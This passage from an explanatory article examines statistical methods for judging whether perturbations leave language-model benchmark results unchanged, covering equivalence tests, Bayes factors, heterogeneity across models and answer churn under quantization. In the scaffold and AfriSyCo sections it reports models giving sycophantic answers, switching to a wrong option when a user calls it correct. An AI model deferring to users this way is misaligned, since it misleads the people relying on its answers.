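Of the 341 comparisons that were not significant, only 74 (22%) showed practical equivalence. The rest were inconclusive. Forty of the 74 came from a single pair, a decision-tree program and a modified version of the same program. Without that pair, the share falls to 12%. Of the 199 significant comparisons, 142 showed a practical difference, 51 were inconclusive and six showed equivalence. On one medical data set, for example, the difference between two classifiers was significant (p = 0.048) but almost certainly smaller than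 1 point.

Benavoli and colleagues chose a prior with which their Bayesian analysis gives the same numbers as the significance test they used, a t-test corrected for overlap between training sets. The prior added no information, so their conclusions differ from those of the significance tests only because they asked whether the difference was negligible.

### Priors, margins and error rates

Frequentists object that Bayesian conclusions depend on a prior that does not come from the data. Two analysts with different priors can report different strengths of evidence for the same result, and one who wants to claim robustness can favor the null by choosing a wide prior on the effect size under the alternative hypothesis.

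Bayesians reply that an equivalence margin is also a judgement. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) acknowledges that the region of practical equivalence has no uniquely correct limits. The reply is fair, but researchers still need to justify the prior, which they can check against the effects of similar perturbations. Users can check the margin against the consequences of an error. The probability of a negligible effect depends on both choices. Pawel and colleagues recommend fixing them before seeing the data and showing how other reasonable choices change the result.

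The threshold for a verdict is also a judgement. Benavoli and colleagues derive their 95% threshold by assuming that a wrong verdict is 20 times as bad as no verdict, so claiming equivalence is worthwhile only if the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 20. If a false claim of robustness were 100 times as bad as no verdict, the threshold would be 99%.

A fixed threshold for the Bayes factor does not guarantee a fixed error rate. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, reran the simulation that Linde et al. had used to recommend Bayes factors over equivalence tests. They adjusted each Bayesian method to wrongly declare equivalence 5% of the time when the true effect was exactly at the margin. The Bayes factor, Kruschke's rule and an optimal frequentist test then performed almost identically, and the width of the prior made practically no difference. TOST was less powerful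 in small samples. The Bayes factor needed a threshold between 4.0 and 196.2, depending on the scenario, so the common threshold of 3 would have produced an error rate above 5% in every scenario.

The same problem arises in the running example. Suppose an analyst with 1,000 items and s = 5 declares a loss or gain negligible when the Bayes factor for an effect within 2 points exceeds 3. If the true loss is exactly 2 points, the analyst will wrongly call it negligible about 46% of the time. Reducing this error rate to 5% requires a threshold of about 30. A Bayesian can answer that the Bayes factor is designed to perform well on average over the effects in the prior, not to provide a worst-case guarantee. Readers who want that guarantee need an equivalence test or a calibrated threshold.

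### Fifteen null results in cancer biology

Pawel and colleagues show how much the choice of criterion can matter. They reanalysed 15 null results that the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology had tried to replicate. Under one of the project's criteria, a replication counted as a success if both the original and new results were non-significant.

| Criterion, applied to both studies | Successes out of 15 |
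|---|---|
| Non-significant result | 11 |
| Equivalence within 0.74 standard deviations | 4 |
| Bayes factor above 3 in favour of no effect | 1 |

The margin of 0.74 standard deviations was already liberal. Reaching 11 successes would have taken a margin of more than 2 standard deviations with equivalence tests or, with Bayes factors, a prior with a standard deviation of almost 20, ten times the value actually used.

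Most of the results were inconclusive because the studies were small. In one pair, the Bayes factors favoured an effect by 1.1 to 1 in the original study and 1.8 to 1 in the replication, so the project had counted two uninformative results as a successful replication. Small robustness benchmarks can mislead in the same way. If a perturbation truly lowers a model's score by 2 points, two independent 250-item studies in the running example will both find no significant effect about 71% of the time.

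The only success by Bayes factor (5 and 4.1) was not one of the four successes by equivalence, because the original study narrowly failed the equivalence test (p = 0.06). Three effects from a much larger pair of studies succeeded by equivalence but not by Bayes factor, because their data were incompatible with an effect of exactly zero but compatible with effects inside the margin.

Pawel and colleagues also analysed four pairs of studies from psychology and experimental philosophy, where most Bayes factors favoured no effect but only one pair passed the equivalence test. The prior helps to explain this difference. It had a standard deviation of 2 on a transformed scale of correlation, which gives a probability of almost a third to correlations stronger than 0.96. Such correlations are very rare in psychology, so the null could easily predict the data better than this alternative. A prior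 half as wide still gave factors above 3 in most cases, but it also gives considerable probability to very strong correlations.

### A null result about moral reasoning across languages

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested whether six language models make different moral judgements in different languages. The hypothesis was that languages carry traces of the institutions their speakers live with. If so, the models' ratings should vary more between languages for dilemmas about institutions, such as bribing an official, than for private dilemmas, such as lying to a friend. The first of two studies collected 48,128 ratings in nine languages, and Powdthavee calls its results "uniformly null" across five hypotheses. In this paper, a Bayes factor above 1 favours an effect, the reverse of the convention used so far.

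| Hypothesis | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings vary more between languages for institutional dilemmas | Bayes factor 0.20 | Moderate evidence against an increase |
| Ratings differ more between languages whose speakers have less similar institutions | Correlation 0.38, p = 0.10, Bayes factor 2.0 | Inconclusive, leaning towards an effect |
| This correlation is stronger for institutional dilemmas | p = 0.31 | Inconclusive |
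| Styles of reasoning vary more between languages for institutional dilemmas | Planned test not run because the coding was unreliable | No test of the hypothesis |
| The Chinese model DeepSeek rates institutional dilemmas in Mandarin differently from Western models (exploratory) | Bayes factor about 18 million | Evidence of a difference |

Only the first result is evidence of absence, and it is weaker than one might expect from the number of ratings, because the comparison used only 15 institutional and nine private dilemmas. The 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.44 to 0.56 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it does not rule out a substantial increase. When Powdthavee analysed two styles of translation separately, the Bayes factors were 1.14 and 0.76, which is practically no evidence either way.

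The Bayes factor of 2.0 for the second hypothesis also appears to be an error. The paper gives the same value for a smaller correlation, 0.11, among the private dilemmas. Both correlations come from the same number of language pairs, so the larger one should have the larger Bayes factor. Powdthavee's stated method gives about 5.2 for the larger correlation and 0.42 for the smaller. Even 5.2 would overstate the evidence, because the method treats the 36 pairs as independent when they come from only nine languages. The test that accounts for this overlap gave the p-value of 0.10. The result is therefore inconclusive and is not evidence that the correlation is absent.

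Powdthavee suggests that naming the institutional problem explicitly triggers a uniform response that the models learned in training. The second study therefore added ambiguous versions of the dilemmas. Variation between languages was significantly greater for these than for private dilemmas, with a standardised difference of 1.11 and a Bayes factor of 6.0. For the explicit versions, the difference was 0.60 and the Bayes factor 1.4. Powdthavee calls variation in the explicit condition "indistinguishable" from that in the private dilemmas and concludes that explicit wording suppresses the effect.

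The data do not establish this suppression. The 95% interval for the explicit condition runs from −0.23 to 1.32, which includes both no difference and the full difference found with ambiguous wording. The study's main planned test, which compared the ambiguous and explicit versions directly, gave a p-value of 0.086 and a Bayes factor of 1.2. Powdthavee acknowledges that this test did not meet its threshold, but still treats the contrast between a significant and a non-significant result as the core finding.

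The evidence for a link with institutional differences was also inconclusive in the ambiguous condition, with a Bayes factor of 0.52. The Bayes factor rose to 29.6 when Powdthavee excluded Chinese after seeing the data. Powdthavee offers reasons why Chinese might be an exception but says the result needs replication in a study that specifies the exclusion in advance.

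## Average effects near zero and differences between models

Studies that test several models often report a pooled effect as their main result, which is the average effect across models, tasks or benchmarks. A pooled effect near zero may mean that the perturbation barely affects any of the models, or that it harms some and helps others by about as much. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure heterogeneity, which is how much the true effect varies between models, tasks or benchmarks.

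### How researchers pool effects

The simplest method combines all the answers and compares the total scores. Every answer then counts equally, so a benchmark with more items has more influence on the result. Meta-analysis, the statistical combination of several results, instead gives more weight to more precise estimates. If y is a model's estimated effect and SE is its standard error, the weight is

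w = 1 / SE²

and

pooled effect = Σ(w × y) / Σw

where Σ means adding up over the models. A model with a standard error of 0.5 points gets four times the weight of a model with a standard error of 1 point.

A common-effect analysis assumes that the true effect is the same for every model. The standard error of the pooled effect is then 1/sqrt(Σw), which is 0.41 points for six models with standard errors of 1 point each. A random-effects analysis allows the true effects to differ and treats the tested models as a sample from a population. It adds the variance between models to each SE² before calculating the weights, which makes the weights more equal and the standard error of the pooled effect larger.

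Both analyses assume that the models' errors are independent. In most benchmark studies, the models answer the same items, so an unusual set of items can shift all the estimates in the same direction. If the six models' errors had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the pooled effect would be 0.65 points instead of 0.41. Shared errors also make the models look more alike, so the usual formulas understate heterogeneity.

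### Q, I squared, tau and the prediction interval

Cochran's Q measures how far the models' effects lie from the pooled effect, relative to their standard errors:

Q = Σ w × (y − pooled effect)²

If the true effects are all equal, Q is on average the number of models minus one, which is its degrees of freedom (df). A much larger Q indicates that the effects differ by more than they would by chance. The p-value comes from comparing Q with a chi-squared distribution.

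I squared is the estimated share of the variation between observed effects that is due to heterogeneity and not to chance:

I² = max(0, (Q − df) / Q)

Tau is the standard deviation of the true effects, in the same units as the effects. The most common estimate, which Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published in 1986, is

tau² = max(0, (Q − df) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw))

If all the models have the same standard error, the estimated variance of the true effects across models is the variance of the observed effects minus SE², or zero if the difference is negative.

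The prediction interval is the range in which the true effect for a new model is expected to lie:

pooled effect ± t × sqrt(tau² + SE(pooled)²)

Here SE(pooled) is the random-effects standard error of the pooled effect. The multiplier t depends on the number of models and is 2.78 for a 95% interval based on six models. As researchers add models, the confidence interval for the pooled effect narrows towards a single value. The prediction interval stays wider because new models will still differ from the average. With very many models, it extends about 1.96 tau on either side of the pooled effect.

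### Three studies of six models

The table shows three hypothetical studies, each with a pooled effect of exactly zero. At the running example's churn of 11.2%, their standard errors correspond to about 1,100, 70 and 28,000 items per model.

| Study | Effects of the six models (points) | Standard error of each (points) | Q | I squared | Tau (points) | 95% prediction interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
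| A | ±4, ±3, ±1 | 1 | 52 | 90% | 3.1 | ±9.3 |
| B | ±4, ±3, ±1 | 4 | 3.25 | 0% | 0 | ±4.5 |
| C | ±0.5, ±0.4, ±0.1 | 0.2 | 21 | 76% | 0.36 | ±1.1 |

In study A, the squared effects, each with a weight of 1, add up to 52, so Q is 52. With 5 degrees of freedom, I squared is 47/52, or 90%. Tau squared is 52/5 − 1 = 9.4, so tau is 3.1 points. The standard error of the pooled effect is sqrt((9.4 + 1)/6), or 1.32 points, and the prediction interval extends 2.78 × sqrt(9.4 + 1.32²) = 9.3 points on either side of zero. The interval is wider than the range of observed effects because six models give only a rough estimate of how much models vary.

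A common-effect analysis of study A would give a 90% confidence interval of ±0.7 points, within an equivalence margin of 2 points. An author could then report equivalence even though one model lost 4 points and another lost 3. A random-effects analysis gives ±2.2 points, slightly wider than the margin allows. But with eight models that differed as much as before (the same tau), the random-effects interval would also fit inside the margin.

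#### I squared is a proportion

By a common rule of thumb, an I squared of 75% is high. Study C exceeds that threshold, but it provides the best evidence of robustness in the table because its whole prediction interval lies within 2 points of zero. I squared gives the share of the observed variation that is real, but not how large that variation is. The statistician Michael Borenstein and colleagues warned in 2017 that it is not an absolute measure of heterogeneity.

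When all the models have the same standard error, the formula simplifies to

I² = tau² / (tau² + SE²)

A tau of 0.36 points gives an I squared of 76% if the standard errors are 0.2 points, but only 11% if they are 1 point. As a benchmark grows, I squared approaches 100% for any nonzero differences between models, however small. Readers who want to know whether the differences matter need tau or the prediction interval.

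#### An I squared of 0% can be a weak null result

Study B has the same observed effects as study A, but its standard errors are so large that chance alone could easily produce them. Its I squared of 0% is only weak evidence that the models respond alike. If the true effects were normally distributed with a tau of 3.1 points, as estimated in study A, a study with standard errors of 4 points would still give an I squared of 0% about 32% of the time, compared with 58% if there were no heterogeneity. That result is therefore only 1.8 times as likely without heterogeneity as with a tau of 3.1 points. The Q test would have just 22% power to detect this tau.

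The prediction interval for study B is misleading for the same reason. It is half as wide as study A's, although study B's data are much noisier, because the formula uses the estimated tau of zero as the true value. A confidence interval for tau avoids this error. In study B, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 6.8 points, so the data are compatible both with identical effects and with differences twice as large as those estimated in study A.

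### Safety scores under three scaffolds

Gringras's study of scaffolds, the programs that organise calls to a model, established equivalence for some averages that conceal large differences. He tested six models available in February 2026: DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2. Each answered 2,617 items directly and through three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools, such as a calculator.
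- The multi-agent scaffold has a second call criticise the first answer, which the model may then revise.
- Map-reduce splits a question into sub-questions, has the model answer each one separately, and combines the results.

The items came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A set drawn from XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The last tests whether models avoid telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy), using opinion questions in which users reveal their own views.

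After exclusions, the analysis covered 60,112 scored answers. The largest exclusion removed Gemini's 2,000 sycophancy answers because an older version of Gemini had produced them. Gringras had preregistered an equivalence margin of 2 points, the smallest difference he thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

In the pooled results, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points. Both losses were statistically significant, but their 90% confidence intervals, −1.2 to −0.3 and −1.4 to −0.3, lay within the margin. Gringras calculated the intervals by resampling items and keeping all the answers to an item together, which accounts for the models having answered the same questions. Map-reduce lowered the pooled score by 7.3 points.

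#### Differences between benchmarks

The next table gives the effects in points for each benchmark. Only four of the 12 comparisons met the 2-point margin.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 (equivalent) | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 (equivalent) | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 (equivalent) | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 (equivalent) | +2.1 | +0.2 |

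In six of the other eight comparisons, the whole 90% interval lay outside the margin, so the effect was clearly larger than 2 points. The remaining two, multi-agent and map-reduce on the sycophancy items, were unresolved.

The multi-agent scaffold's pooled effect is small because gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy nearly cancel a large loss on BBQ. The result therefore depends on which benchmarks are included. Based on the figures in the table, leaving out BBQ would turn the pooled loss of 0.8 points into a gain of about 2.3, while leaving out only TruthfulQA would increase the loss to about 3.2.

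The BBQ result is itself an average of opposite changes. Some BBQ questions come with a passage that contains the answer, and on these the multi-agent scaffold lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. On the others, where the passage lacks the answer and the correct response is that it cannot be determined, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%.

#### Differences between models

The effects also varied between models. The table applies the formulas for heterogeneity to Gringras's published scores for each model, averaged over the benchmarks.

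| Scaffold | Range of the six models' effects (points) | I squared | Tau (points) | 95% prediction interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −2.8 to +2.4 | 65% | 1.6 | −6 to +4 |
| Multi-agent | −3.9 to +3.8 | 81% | 2.4 | −8 to +7 |
| Map-reduce | −15.5 to +0.9 | 97% | 7.4 | −29 to +15 |

These figures are approximate because the calculation treats the direct and scaffolded answers as unrelated, which probably overstates the standard errors and so understates the heterogeneity. Gemini's average also covers only three benchmarks. Even so, the prediction intervals for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold extend far beyond the 2-point margin that their pooled effects met. Someone adding one of these scaffolds to a new model could not assume that the model's safety score would stay within 2 points of its original value.

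The most extreme case is map-reduce on the sycophancy items. The score is the share of answers that resist the user's view.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

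The pooled effect was +0.4 points and far from significant, but the standard deviation of effects between models (tau) was about 13 points. In the equivalence test, which used only items with answers in both conditions, the 90% interval ran from −1.5 to +2.1 points and extended past the equivalence margin by less than a tenth of a point. A slightly larger benchmark could easily have led to a finding of equivalence, even though the scaffold changed the scores of two of the five models by more than 16 points.

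The difference may be partly due to starting scores. Opus had the highest and Llama the lowest, so Opus had more room to fall and Llama more room to rise. Gringras also found that Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions on 50% of the items, compared with 26% for Llama, and that answers were more often sycophantic when this happened. He looked for this pattern after seeing the results and does not claim that it caused the difference.

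He tested whether map-reduce's losses on BBQ and TruthfulQA occurred because the scaffold usually left the multiple-choice options out of the sub-questions. Restoring the options on 200 items recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of Llama's 7.5-point loss.

Gringras also calculated that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Like I squared, this is a proportion, so it can be small even when some effects are large. For example, DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA was 47.5 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst.

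A pooled effect is still useful for estimating how the total number of unsafe answers would change for a company that sent this mix of questions to all six models in about equal numbers. But most users choose one model for one purpose, and they need the result for that combination, which is less precise. The study had 80% power to detect a drop of about 5.8 points for one model on one 500-item benchmark, so a non-significant result for a single combination is weak evidence of robustness.

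### Opposite effects across subjects

*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing the answers to similar problems helps a model solve scientific problems. A typical task gave temperature readings from a cooling object and asked when it would reach a certain temperature. In one condition, the prompt also contained ten example problems with their final answers, all generated by the same formula as the test problem. The examples were correct and did not change the right answer, so a model that knew the formula did not need them.

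GPT-5.2 attempted 60 tasks 50 times in each condition. Its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 71.8%, but the effect differed greatly between subjects.

| Subject | Effect (points) | p-value | Without examples | With ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoscience | +13.3 | Below 0.001 | 55.3% | 68.7% |
| Biology | +1.3 | 0.54 | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Physics | +0.2 | 1.00 | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Chemistry | −6.2 | 0.007 | 66.0% | 59.8% |
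| Economics | −15.7 | Below 0.001 | 88.3% | 72.7% |

The standard deviation of the effect across the five subjects (tau) is about 10 points. The two largest effects of giving examples, a drop in economics and a gain in geoscience, are unlikely to be flukes of one model, since three other models' scores moved in the same directions.

Jang and colleagues argue that in every subject the examples made the model rely less on formulas and more on fitting patterns to numbers. The share of answers that relied on a known formula fell by 6 to 20 percentage points in each subject. This reduced accuracy in economics, where the formulas had worked well, but in geoscience the formulas had given the right answer only 54% of the time.

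Most of the gain in geoscience came from answers that still relied on a formula, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 71.6%, rather than from this change of method. The model may have learned from the examples which convention a task used, such as whether to add or subtract a shift in depth.

The model's accuracy barely changed in physics and biology, but the share of formula-based answers fell by 6 points in physics and 13 in biology. A null result for accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a change in how the model works, and a claim of invariance covers only the measure the researchers tested.

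The p-values for individual subjects assume that the 600 attempts in each subject are independent, but each subject has only 12 tasks, with 50 attempts at each. To draw a conclusion about chemistry problems in general, an analyst should treat the 12 chemistry tasks as the sample. If the observed effects on those tasks had a standard deviation above about 9.8 points, the 95% interval for the average loss of 6.2 points would include zero.

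### Opposite effects across prompts

Effects can also cancel across ways of prompting a model. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight models on 1,886 questions in English and Mandarin Chinese about what a speaker means, for example when someone is being ironic. It used three prompting methods, which asked the model to answer directly, to reason step by step first, or to consider first what the speaker was thinking. Each method had three wordings.

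Averaged over the methods, wording had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.81). The table shows the scores behind this null result.

| Prompting method | First wording | Second wording | Third wording | p-value for wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.2% | 65.0% | 65.3% | 0.77 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65.8% | 66.4% | 64.8% | Below 0.001 |
| Speaker's thoughts | 66.8% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 0.006 |
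| Average | 65.9% | 66.1% | 66.2% | 0.81 |

The third wording gave the lowest score with step-by-step reasoning and the highest when the model considered the speaker's thoughts, so the averages differ by only a quarter of a point. Within each method, the gaps between wordings are also small, at most 2 points, so these results show sensitivity to wording but not necessarily enough to matter.

The overall average is also hard to interpret because "the third wording" differs between methods. For step-by-step reasoning, the model was told to consider each answer option in turn. For the speaker's thoughts, it was asked what the speaker meant beyond the literal words. These instructions may change what the model does, so they are only loosely perturbations.

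The same problem appears on a larger scale in the comparison between languages, where Cao and colleagues found no significant average effect (p = 0.13). But models from Chinese developers scored 3.3 points higher in Chinese than in English, while other models scored 9.7 points lower, and the difference between the two groups was significant.

### Can a few models or prompts stand for a population?

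A researcher who claims just that six named models are robust needs only an equivalence test for each one. A prediction interval supports a broader claim about untested models, but it treats the tested models as a random sample from the same population.

Researchers rarely choose models at random and usually pick well-known ones they can access. The population of models also changes as companies release new ones. Gringras chose models from six developers on three continents to make his sample diverse, but he did not test small models or specialised reasoning models. Prediction intervals calculated from his scores are therefore a rough guide to similar chat models and may be too narrow for others.

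With only six models, a single model can strongly affect the result. Gringras repeated his analysis without Opus, partly because he had used it to build much of his software. The pooled loss under map-reduce fell from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small losses under the other two scaffolds were no longer significant.

Related models provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. The eight models in Cao and colleagues' study belong to only four families. Of the four from non-Chinese developers, three are versions of Llama, which scored 11 to 15 points lower in Chinese than in English. The fourth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored only 0.6 points lower. The group's apparent weakness in Chinese could therefore be a weakness of Llama. The difference between the groups remained when Cao and colleagues left out any single model, but at least two Llama models stayed in the group each time. They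 acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effect of a model's origin from that of its family, and they treat the pattern as descriptive.

Prompts raise the same problem. In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions in six African languages. When a model answered correctly, they sent a follow-up in English that named a wrong option, either as a possible answer or as the correct one. The models chose the wrong option 30.4 points more often when the follow-up called it correct than when it called it possible. This effect is large, but an average near zero would leave the same uncertainty about wording.

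The narrow 95% interval for this average, 28.4 to 32.3 points, reflects uncertainty about the questions but treats the study's three sets of wordings as the only ones of interest. The effects with the three sets were 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 points. When Awuni and colleagues also resampled the wordings, the interval widened to 20.7 to 42.0 points. They caution that even this interval does not cover untested wordings. Resampling three sets can never produce an average outside the range of those three.

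If the three sets are treated as a random sample of all possible wordings, the 95% interval for the average effect is about 2 to 58 points. The standard prediction interval for a new wording would extend about 165 points on either side of the average. Two percentages cannot differ by more than 100 points, so three wordings are too few for this calculation. More questions would not solve this problem, but with ten sets of wordings that varied as much as these three, the interval for the average would extend about 8 points on either side.

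## Equal scores and changed answers

A model's score can stay the same while many of its answers change. In the running example, the score falls by 0.8 points, but 11.2% of the items switch between right and wrong. Given only the two scores, the share of items that switch could be anywhere from 0.8% to 40.8%. It would be 40.8% if every item the model originally got wrong became right. Researchers who claim that a perturbation leaves individual answers unchanged therefore have to count the changes.

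### McNemar's test

The standard significance test for paired right-or-wrong results is McNemar's test, published in 1947. It uses only the items whose result changes and asks whether losses and gains are equally likely. With b items lost and c gained, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Comparing this statistic with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom gives the p-value. In the running example, the statistic is 64/112 = 0.57 and the p-value is 0.45. An exact version of the test treats each changed item as a fair coin toss and gives a p-value of 0.51. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend a one-sided exact version, which tests only for losses.

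The null hypothesis of equal scores can be true even when a perturbation changes a large share of the answers, as long as the number of correct answers lost equals the number gained. The table shows three ways a score can drop by 0.8 points on 1,000 items.

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Churn | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.008 |
| 60 | 52 | 11.2% | 0.51 |
| 208 | 200 | 40.8% | 0.73 |

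The p-value rises with churn because changes in both directions add noise to the difference. Someone who took a high p-value as a sign of stability would prefer the model that changed 40% of its results to the one that changed less than 1%.

Higher churn makes an equivalence test harder to pass, but the test sets no upper limit on churn. If the true average effect were zero, a perturbation with 40.8% churn would need fewer than 9,000 items to have an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 2 points.

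### Evidence from compressed models

Much of the evidence on churn comes from studies of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Developers usually want the quantized model to be a drop-in replacement for the original, and they often cite nearly equal benchmark scores as evidence that it is.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, drew attention to the changed answers that such scores don't show and called them "flips". They compared six quantization methods on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of items changed between right and wrong. Their count, like churn in the running example, leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those changes on multiple-choice tasks would raise the count by another 20% to 40%.

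Losses and gains nearly balance, even though most answers start out right and a wrong answer to a four-option question must change to the one right option to count as a gain. Dutta and colleagues found that models are less sure of their wrong answers, so small disturbances change those more often. On MMLU, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of Llama 2 70B's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Changed wrong answers also landed on the right option somewhat more than a third of the time.

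The August 2026 audit *Certifying Compressed Language Models* collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records. The two accuracies were exactly equal in 145 of them, but median churn in these ties was 7.2%, and only 17 had no churn at all. In the most extreme case, out of 198 questions, the compressed model missed 34 that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 34 that the original had missed. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 1.0, although about a third of the results had changed. Exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on such a small test, and the audit presents this case as an illustration rather than a typical result.

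The public records do not represent all compressed models. Most of the comparisons involve models from 2023 that volunteers had compressed, and the median churn in these was 13.7%. Among newer models from one company, the median was 4.8%. In both groups, the median churn was about five times the median change in accuracy.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, found similar cancellation in reward models, which score answers and are used to train other models or to choose the best of several answers. Quantizing one reward model changed its accuracy from 88.41% to 88.38% on 2,985 pairs of answers. It turned 60 correct decisions wrong and corrected 59 others. The p-value for the change in accuracy was therefore 1.00, even though 3.99% of the decisions had changed.

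A larger benchmark does not remove the problem. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested a 4-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter model on 31,275 questions. The 4-bit version missed 436 questions that the original model got right and got right 430 that the original missed, a net loss of six.

Some studies report the overlap, the share of items that both versions get right, instead of the changes. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure based on this overlap, called "correctness agreement". In the running example, the overlap is 74.0%. Readers who also know the two scores can calculate the churn by adding the scores and subtracting twice the overlap: 80.0 + 79.2 − 148.0 = 11.2%.

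### A standard for certifying equal scores

The audit also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a numerical margin in advance, and none came with item-level results for the tasks in question, so outsiders could not calculate the churn. The audit proposes that authors of such claims should

- declare an equivalence margin;
- run a paired equivalence test at that margin;
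- report churn next to the change in score;
- compare the number of items with the number required;
- release the result for every item.

The number of items required depends on churn, and the audit gives typical values for 11 families of benchmarks. Compression typically changes 14.0% of results on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, a harder set of science questions, so at a margin of 2 points the audit recommends 2,164 items for MMLU and 749 for GPQA.

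These sample sizes are too small for the stated 80% power when the true difference is zero. The audit sets the margin at 2.49 standard errors instead of the 2.93 needed, which gives about 60% power. Reaching 80% takes about 39% more items, or roughly 3,000 for MMLU.

The standard covers only the average score. Authors must report how many answers change under the perturbation, but a model can pass no matter how many do. A claim about individual answers needs a separate limit on these changes, and setting one requires knowing how many answers would change without the perturbation.

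### How often a model disagrees with itself

Running the same model twice on the same items also changes some of its answers. Kübler and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.3 for one experiment because it changed about 20% of a model's results on MMLU-Pro.

Some answers still change at temperature zero. When Kübler and colleagues repeated the same command, 1.31% of 25,282 results changed. Switching hardware or software, which in theory should not affect the output, changed between 2.4% and 2.8% of results. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can alter the last digit. If two next words are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks and everything that follows.

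A study should therefore compare the churn under the perturbation with the churn between two unperturbed runs. In the running example, if two unperturbed runs disagreed on 1% of items, most of the 11.2% churn would be due to the perturbation. If they disagreed on 11%, there would be little evidence that the perturbation had any effect.

A more exact comparison also uses two perturbed runs. For one item, let p be the chance of a right answer without the perturbation and q the chance with it. If runs are independent, the chances of disagreement are

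two unperturbed runs: 2p(1 − p)

two perturbed runs: 2q(1 − q)

one of each: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (p − q)², the excess churn. Its average over items is zero only if the perturbation doesn't change the chance of a right answer on any item.

Unperturbed runs alone can give a misleading baseline. Suppose a perturbation raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 90%. Two unperturbed runs disagree 48% of the time, but an unperturbed and a perturbed run disagree only 42% of the time, so the perturbation seems to reduce churn. Two perturbed runs disagree 18% of the time. Averaging the 48% and 18% gives a baseline of 33%. The 42% exceeds this by 9 points, or 0.09, which is the square of the 0.3 change in the chance of a right answer.

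The excess is a squared quantity, so it can be small even when the changes are sizeable. An excess of 0.8 points could mean that 0.8% of items went from always right to always wrong, or that every item's chance of a right answer shifted by about 9 points.

#### Measured baselines

In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) measured a baseline for judging changes to the software that serves a model. He ran a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,380 items at temperature zero, restarting it three times and running it twice more with the items in a different order. He then tested seven speed-ups that would not affect the output if arithmetic were exact, and a lower-precision cache for the model's intermediate results.

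| Comparison | Churn |
|---|---|
| Restarting the model | 1.38% |
| Reordering the items | 1.72% |
| Seven "exact" speed-ups | 1.47% to 1.78% |
| Lower-precision cache | 3.36% |

The conclusion depends on the baseline. Three of the speed-ups caused significantly more churn than restarting, but none of the three caused significantly more than reordering. Reordering is the more relevant baseline because the order of requests varies in ordinary use. The cache caused clearly more churn than either baseline, although its 0.13-point gain in accuracy passed an equivalence test with a 1-point margin.

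Rane checked the explanation with software that makes the arithmetic independent of which requests the computer processes together. With this software, restarts, reordering and all seven speed-ups produced identical text on every item, but the cache still changed 3.91% of results.

"Not significantly above the baseline" is itself a null result, so Rane also set a tolerance. A change passed if the upper confidence limit on its excess churn was at most 0.5 points. Under the ordinary software, two of the seven speed-ups passed and five were inconclusive.

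A baseline from a single pair of runs is unreliable. Rane's three pairs of restarts differed on 25 to 62 items, and one unchanged restart failed his test because the other two happened to agree unusually well. He recommends at least three baseline runs. Blagojevich and Sunderland found even more variation when they started the same 4-bit model three times, with the pairs disagreeing on 4, 22 and 22 of 2,400 decisions. Quantizing to 4 bits changed 84 to 139 decisions, well above any of these baselines, but the effect of 8-bit quantization was sometimes hard to distinguish from them.

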